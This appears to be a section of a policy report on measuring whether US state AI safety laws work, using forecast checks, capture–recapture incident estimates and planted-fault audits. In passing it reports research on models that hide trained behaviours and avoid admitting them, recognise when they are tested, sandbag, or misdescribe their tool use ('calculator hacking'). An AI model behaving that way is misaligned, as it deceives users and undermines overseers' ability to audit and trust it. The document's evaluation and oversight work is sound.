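The transfer works if the borrowed tools make a catastrophe less likely. Nobody can measure that directly, so the most useful evidence will come from tests that each tool could fail. These tests would check whether forecasts turn out to be right, whether companies report their incidents, and whether auditors find deliberately planted faults. Researchers could start most of these tests within a few years, but the laws passed so far provide for almost none of them.

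### Four levels of evidence

Suppose a developer in Illinois publishes its first audit report. This is the weakest evidence, because it shows only that the law has produced a document. If the report shows that the developer skipped three of the twelve biology tests it had promised, the audit has found a fault. If the developer then delays its next model to run those tests and adds a filter because of the results, the audit has changed a decision. The strongest evidence would be that the filter stopped somebody from getting help with a pathogen, because the audit would then have reduced harm.

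Anyone can count documents, but counting faults usually requires reading the unredacted reports. Showing that an audit changed a decision is harder, because the developer might have made the same change anyway. A regulator could ask the developer to record its planned release date and safeguards before seeing the auditor's findings, then compare that plan with what the developer does. A developer could cheat by recording a reckless plan and then improving on it, but most lawyers would advise against putting such a plan on record.

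Most of the evidence on frontier AI so far is at the two lower levels. The outside reviewers found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, for example, but did not check the company's fixes. The Gujarat trial could measure harm because instruments can measure a factory's pollution on any working day.

Harm from companion chatbots is also hard to count. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) points out that coroners and doctors rarely record whether a person had been talking to an AI system. Recorded cases could therefore rise after Adam's Law simply because more coroners and doctors start asking. California would get better evidence if coroners began asking about AI use in every suspected suicide now, before most of the law's duties start in July 2027.

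Even perfect records would not help much in judging whether a law prevents catastrophes. Suppose a law halves the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, which would be a great success. The chance of a decade without one rises only from 82% to 90%, so such a decade is likely with or without the law. As the rule of three also implies, ten years is too short a record to measure such a small risk.

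### What can stand in for a catastrophe?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission both counts and scores precursors. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calculates how likely events at working plants were to lead to reactor core damage, given what had already gone wrong. A score of 1 in 1,000 means that if the same event happened 1,000 times, about one would damage the core. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24 as possible precursors (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

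An AI regulator could not yet calculate such scores, but a panel of experts could sort incidents into broad bands by how many more safeguards would have had to fail before many people were hurt. Two panels should rate the same incidents separately. If they often disagree, the ratings are probably too unreliable to show a trend.

Detection delay, the time between a model's unauthorised action and the developer noticing it, is easier to measure. An agent that goes unnoticed for two months can do far more damage than one stopped within an hour, whatever its goal. Illinois requires an incident report to include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. Officials could still estimate the discovery date to within about three days, because the report is due within 72 hours of discovery. In California the deadline is usually 15 days, so the estimate would be rougher.

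A falling delay between incidents and their discovery would be good evidence that monitoring is improving, but not that a law caused the improvement. The measure can also favor careless companies. Searching old records turns up incidents with very long delays, so a company that never searches them will appear to notice problems faster.

### Do results before release predict behaviour afterwards?

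The obvious way to check pre-release testing is to record what the tests predict and compare it with what happens after release. OpenAI has tried this on its own models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. They had the unreleased model write the next reply, then used another model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about its use of tools. After release, they graded real conversations in the same way. In total, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

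Researchers compared the simulation method with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, which covers only prohibited content. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. The usual test was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Either method would satisfy a law that requires only "testing".

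The simulation was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Calculator hacking is fairly harmless, but an error of that size in a forecast of dangerous behaviour would matter a great deal.

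Realistic simulated conversations also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. It labelled the simulated conversations as tests at close to the same rate as the real ones.

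A regulator could make this routine. The developer would file its forecasts before release, with a range for each rate, and report the actual rates three months later. If it gives 90% ranges for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, about 18 of the actual rates should fall inside them. If only 12 do, the developer is overconfident and its next forecasts deserve less trust. The forecasts should also be more accurate than assuming that nothing will change, which OpenAI's were not consistently.

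Someone outside OpenAI would need to check the grading, since OpenAI designed and ran the study and used its own model as the grader. Outsiders can already run a weaker version of the study. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their predictions of which of two models would do better were right about 64% of the time.

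Simulated conversations can't reliably test for very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Tests of dangerous capabilities need a different check. Before release, a developer could state the hardest hacking or biology task that its testers got the model to complete. If outsiders get the same model to complete much harder tasks within a few months, the original testers did not try hard enough.

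### How many incidents go unreported?

A regulator can estimate how many incidents went unreported by comparing two lists of incidents. The method is called capture–recapture, after the way ecologists estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose companies report 20 incidents to the state, outsiders independently find 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The companies reported 6 of the 15 that outsiders found, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is

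20 × 15 / 6 = 50

and 21 of those 50 are on neither list. With numbers this small, statisticians prefer a slightly different formula, which *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* attributes to Chapman. It adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end: 21 × 16 / 7 − 1 = 47. The estimate is very uncertain either way. A rough 95% range runs from the 29 incidents already known to almost 70.

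The US government has used this method to check its counts of people killed by police officers. *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (Banks, Couzens and Planty) compared two federal lists of these deaths. One list contained about 49% of the estimated total and the other 46%, while 28% of the deaths were on neither. The first list's coverage had risen to 69% by 2011, after officials started searching the web for cases. If official lists can miss half of these deaths, official lists of AI incidents could easily miss an agent that briefly got onto the internet.

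The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. That is probably false for AI, because a conspicuous incident is harder for a company to hide and easier for a journalist to find. Doctors are likewise more likely to report severe cases of disease, as *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* explains. The two lists then overlap more than the method assumes, so the estimated total is too low.

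The error can be large. Suppose there are really 150 incidents, 25 conspicuous and 125 quiet.

| | Conspicuous | Quiet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 25 | 125 | 150 |
| Reported by companies | 15 (60%) | 5 (4%) | 20 |
| Found by outsiders | 10 (40%) | 5 (4%) | 15 |
| Expected on both lists | 6 | 0.2 | About 6 |

The lists are the same size as before and overlap by about the same amount, so the formula still gives a total of about 50. The true total is about 150, so companies reported 13% of the incidents, not the 40% implied by the formula.

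The estimate can also be too high. If employees go to the press mainly about incidents their company has kept quiet, the lists will overlap too little. Researchers can't test directly whether two lists are independent, according to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a paper on workplace deaths in Norway. A third list helps to reveal dependence, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. For AI, the third might come from cloud providers, or from companies that discover an intruder on their own servers.

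Existing public incident lists would need a lot of work first. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' securities filings, warns that incident databases depend on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) cautions that its counts reflect who publishes and can't show how often incidents occur. Many public entries also exist only because the company disclosed the incident, and counting those as found by outsiders would inflate the overlap.

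Matching the lists is also difficult. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the two best-known databases define incidents differently, and that one can split a single event into several entries as news coverage continues. Failing to recognise three of the six matches in the first example would double the estimate from 50 to 100.

### Can auditors find faults that somebody planted?

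An audit might find nothing because the company is careful or because the auditor missed problems. A regulator can tell which by planting faults and seeing how many the auditor finds. With the help of a few people at the company, it could remove the record of a safety test, change the date on a release approval, or add an unauthorized account to a copy of the access list. It can do all of this without switching off a real safeguard.

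However, small trials give only rough estimates of how many faults an auditor would catch. An auditor who finds 7 of 10 planted faults has a detection rate between about 35% and 93%, with 95% confidence. For one who finds 4 of 10, the range is about 12% to 74%, so the regulator couldn't confidently say which auditor was better. Even finding 70 of 100 leaves a range of about 60% to 79%. These ranges also assume that missing one fault doesn't make missing another more likely, but an auditor who never opens the access logs will miss every fault in them.

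Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have already done something similar with AI models in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent investigating the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with the best extra tool.

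The success rate depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned it from example conversations. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that an auditor who finds one kind of planted fault will find others, let alone faults that arise by accident.

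Every AuditBench model had a planted fault, and the agent was allowed ten guesses, so the result doesn't show how often the agent would raise false alarms. Trials should also include models without planted faults, because otherwise an auditor who calls everything suspicious would appear to succeed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller blinded exercise that included such models. It found false alarms but had too few models to estimate detection rates.

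A crime laboratory in Houston tests its firearms examiners with planted cases. Staff from a separate division slip mock cases into the examiners' work, at about 5% of the normal caseload, without telling them which cases are fake (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022, *Blind testing in firearms*). Most laboratories use open tests instead, which may overstate the ability of the people taking them because they know they are being tested. Tests of AI models evidently have the same problem.

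Over five and a half years and 51 mock cases, the Houston examiners never wrongly matched two items or wrongly ruled out a match. But they answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. Some of those answers were reasonable, since the laboratory had deliberately included poor evidence. An AI auditor could likewise avoid errors by writing "insufficient evidence" whenever a question was hard, so a regulator should count those answers separately.

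Passing such a test would not prove that an auditor does well on real cases, but if an auditor missed most of the planted faults, its clean reports would be very weak evidence that faults are absent. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares the test to calibrating an instrument, where passing does not guarantee accurate measurements in the field but failing invalidates any claim to accuracy.

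Illinois would probably need to amend its law before trying this. The law bans large developers from making materially false statements about how they comply with their frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but a company's lawyers would want stronger legal protection before the company helped falsify a record, even at the state's request.

### Are different state laws a natural experiment?

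Differences between state laws look useful to researchers. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers, while California and New York do not. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Economists often learn from such differences by comparing people on either side of a state border.

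Comparing states with different rules works poorly here because the same few companies operate everywhere. A developer has one set of models and usually one safety team. If an Illinois audit leads it to fix its monitoring, Californians benefit as well, and a comparison between the two states will show no difference even though the audit worked. Likewise, a company that must tell New York about an incident within 72 hours has little reason to wait the 15 days that California allows.

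Researchers could compare developers before and after a law takes effect, but it would be hard to separate the law's effect from other changes. The models will have changed, and so will the rules elsewhere, since the New York and Illinois reporting duties both begin on January 1, 2027. The July 2026 break-in had already led companies to tighten their testing. Known incidents may also rise after a reporting law starts because more of them are reported.

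A third option is to compare companies just above the $500 million revenue threshold, which need audits in Illinois, with those just below it, which don't. This design works well when hundreds of similar companies have revenues near the threshold, but very few companies train frontier models, and a laboratory with $450 million in revenue may differ from a much larger one in almost every other respect. Developers that cross the threshold later will start their audits on different dates, which makes it a little easier to separate the effect of an audit from the effects of other events that year.

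Companion chatbots are a more promising subject because an operator can easily give a child in California different settings from a child in another state. Testers could open accounts in both states and see whether the one-hour limit appears. If it appears only in California, the law is probably the reason. If it appears everywhere, either the law's effect has spread beyond California or the company would have set the limit anyway, and testers would need results from before July 2027 to tell which. Operators with less than $500 million in revenue don't need audits until 2032, so researchers could also compare them with larger operators for about three years.

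A regulator could run a better experiment than the one the states have created by accident. Because there are so few developers, it could randomly choose topics within each company's audit instead of choosing whole companies. Illinois frameworks cover ten topics, so five developers would provide 50 combinations of company and topic. The state could pick 25 at random for a much deeper audit, then have a second team look for faults in all 50 a year later. If the deeply audited topics had clearly fewer faults, the regulator could credit the deeper audits. Companies might apply lessons from one topic to others, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

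### Results that would count against the transfer

Supporters of a law can explain away almost any disappointing result, so researchers should say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

For audits, the worst result would be a series of clean reports followed by serious faults that were visible in records the auditor had or could have requested. One such case would prove little, since every auditor misses something. The same pattern at several developers would suggest that the audits do not work. A fault that no auditor could have seen would be a reason to give auditors more access.

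It would be a bad sign for incident reporting if serious events kept falling outside the legal definition, as the July 2026 break-in already does in California. That case counts more against the definition, which legislators can rewrite, than against reporting itself. If they widen the definition and regulators still learn about most serious events from the news, the problem goes beyond the definition. It would also be a bad sign if the state received good reports and another developer then made the same mistake because nobody had passed on the warning.

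If forecasts based on testing were never more accurate than assuming the same result as last time, that would show that the tests add little information about ordinary misbehaviour. A developer might also predict a danger correctly and still release the model without better safeguards, which would be a failure of the law rather than of the test.

Researchers can also track how companies change their own safety rules. When a large developer makes a material change to its framework, Illinois will require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anyone could count how often developers loosen a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed it. Some changes will have good reasons, such as a better test. But if most changes loosen the rules, passing a compliance audit will be weaker evidence of safety each year.

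### When will the data appear?

The first official figures are due within weeks, but the first audits are still more than a year away.

- **January 1, 2027:** California's Office of Emergency Services owes the legislature its first yearly report on critical safety incidents, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Large frontier developers must also have filed a disclosure statement to operate in Illinois, which will publish a list of those that have filed.
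- **July 1, 2027:** Adam's Law starts to require risk assessments and published child safety policies.
- **January 1, 2028:** New York's first yearly report is due, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. In Illinois, the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin. California's complaint channel for chatbots must be open, and operators must have tested with children and parents whether they can find and use the safety features.
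- **During 2028 or early 2029:** The first Illinois audit reports should appear. The law sets no date for finishing an audit, but the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it.
- **January 1, 2029:** Illinois's first yearly report on incidents is due, as are the first child safety audits of existing chatbots in California.
- **By about April 2029:** Chatbot operators that receive their audit reports at the deadline must publish a high-level summary, since they have 90 days to do so.

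According to GovBuddy's summary of Adam's Law, California's Attorney General will publish a yearly public report on the audits, starting in 2028. The enacted text on the same page doesn't require this report, so researchers can't count on it.

Much of the most useful data will stay confidential. California's frontier law exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and employees' reports from public-records requests, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. New York exempts the incident reports and risk assessments. Illinois exempts all three, along with unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that the state receives. Under Adam's Law, full audit reports and risk assessments can stay private, and so can the results of operators' tests with families.

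Outsiders won't be able to use capture–recapture on the three states' anonymised yearly reports, because they can't tell which of the reported incidents are also on their own list. Adding up the states' totals could also overcount incidents, because one event could appear in all three reports.

State officials could do the matching themselves and publish only the estimate. They would need to give each incident the same reference number in every state and record when it happened, and when and how the company noticed it. They would also need to know how much each developer uses its models, because ten incidents in a million agent runs is a much lower rate than ten in a thousand.

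For everything else, vetted researchers would need to see the confidential files. Governments already let researchers study tax and census records in secure rooms, and officials check what the researchers take out. States could treat incident reports and audits the same way. Illinois would probably have to change its law first, because the law limits access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. There is time to arrange this access before the first audits arrive. The baseline measurements are more urgent, because nobody can collect them once the duties have begun.
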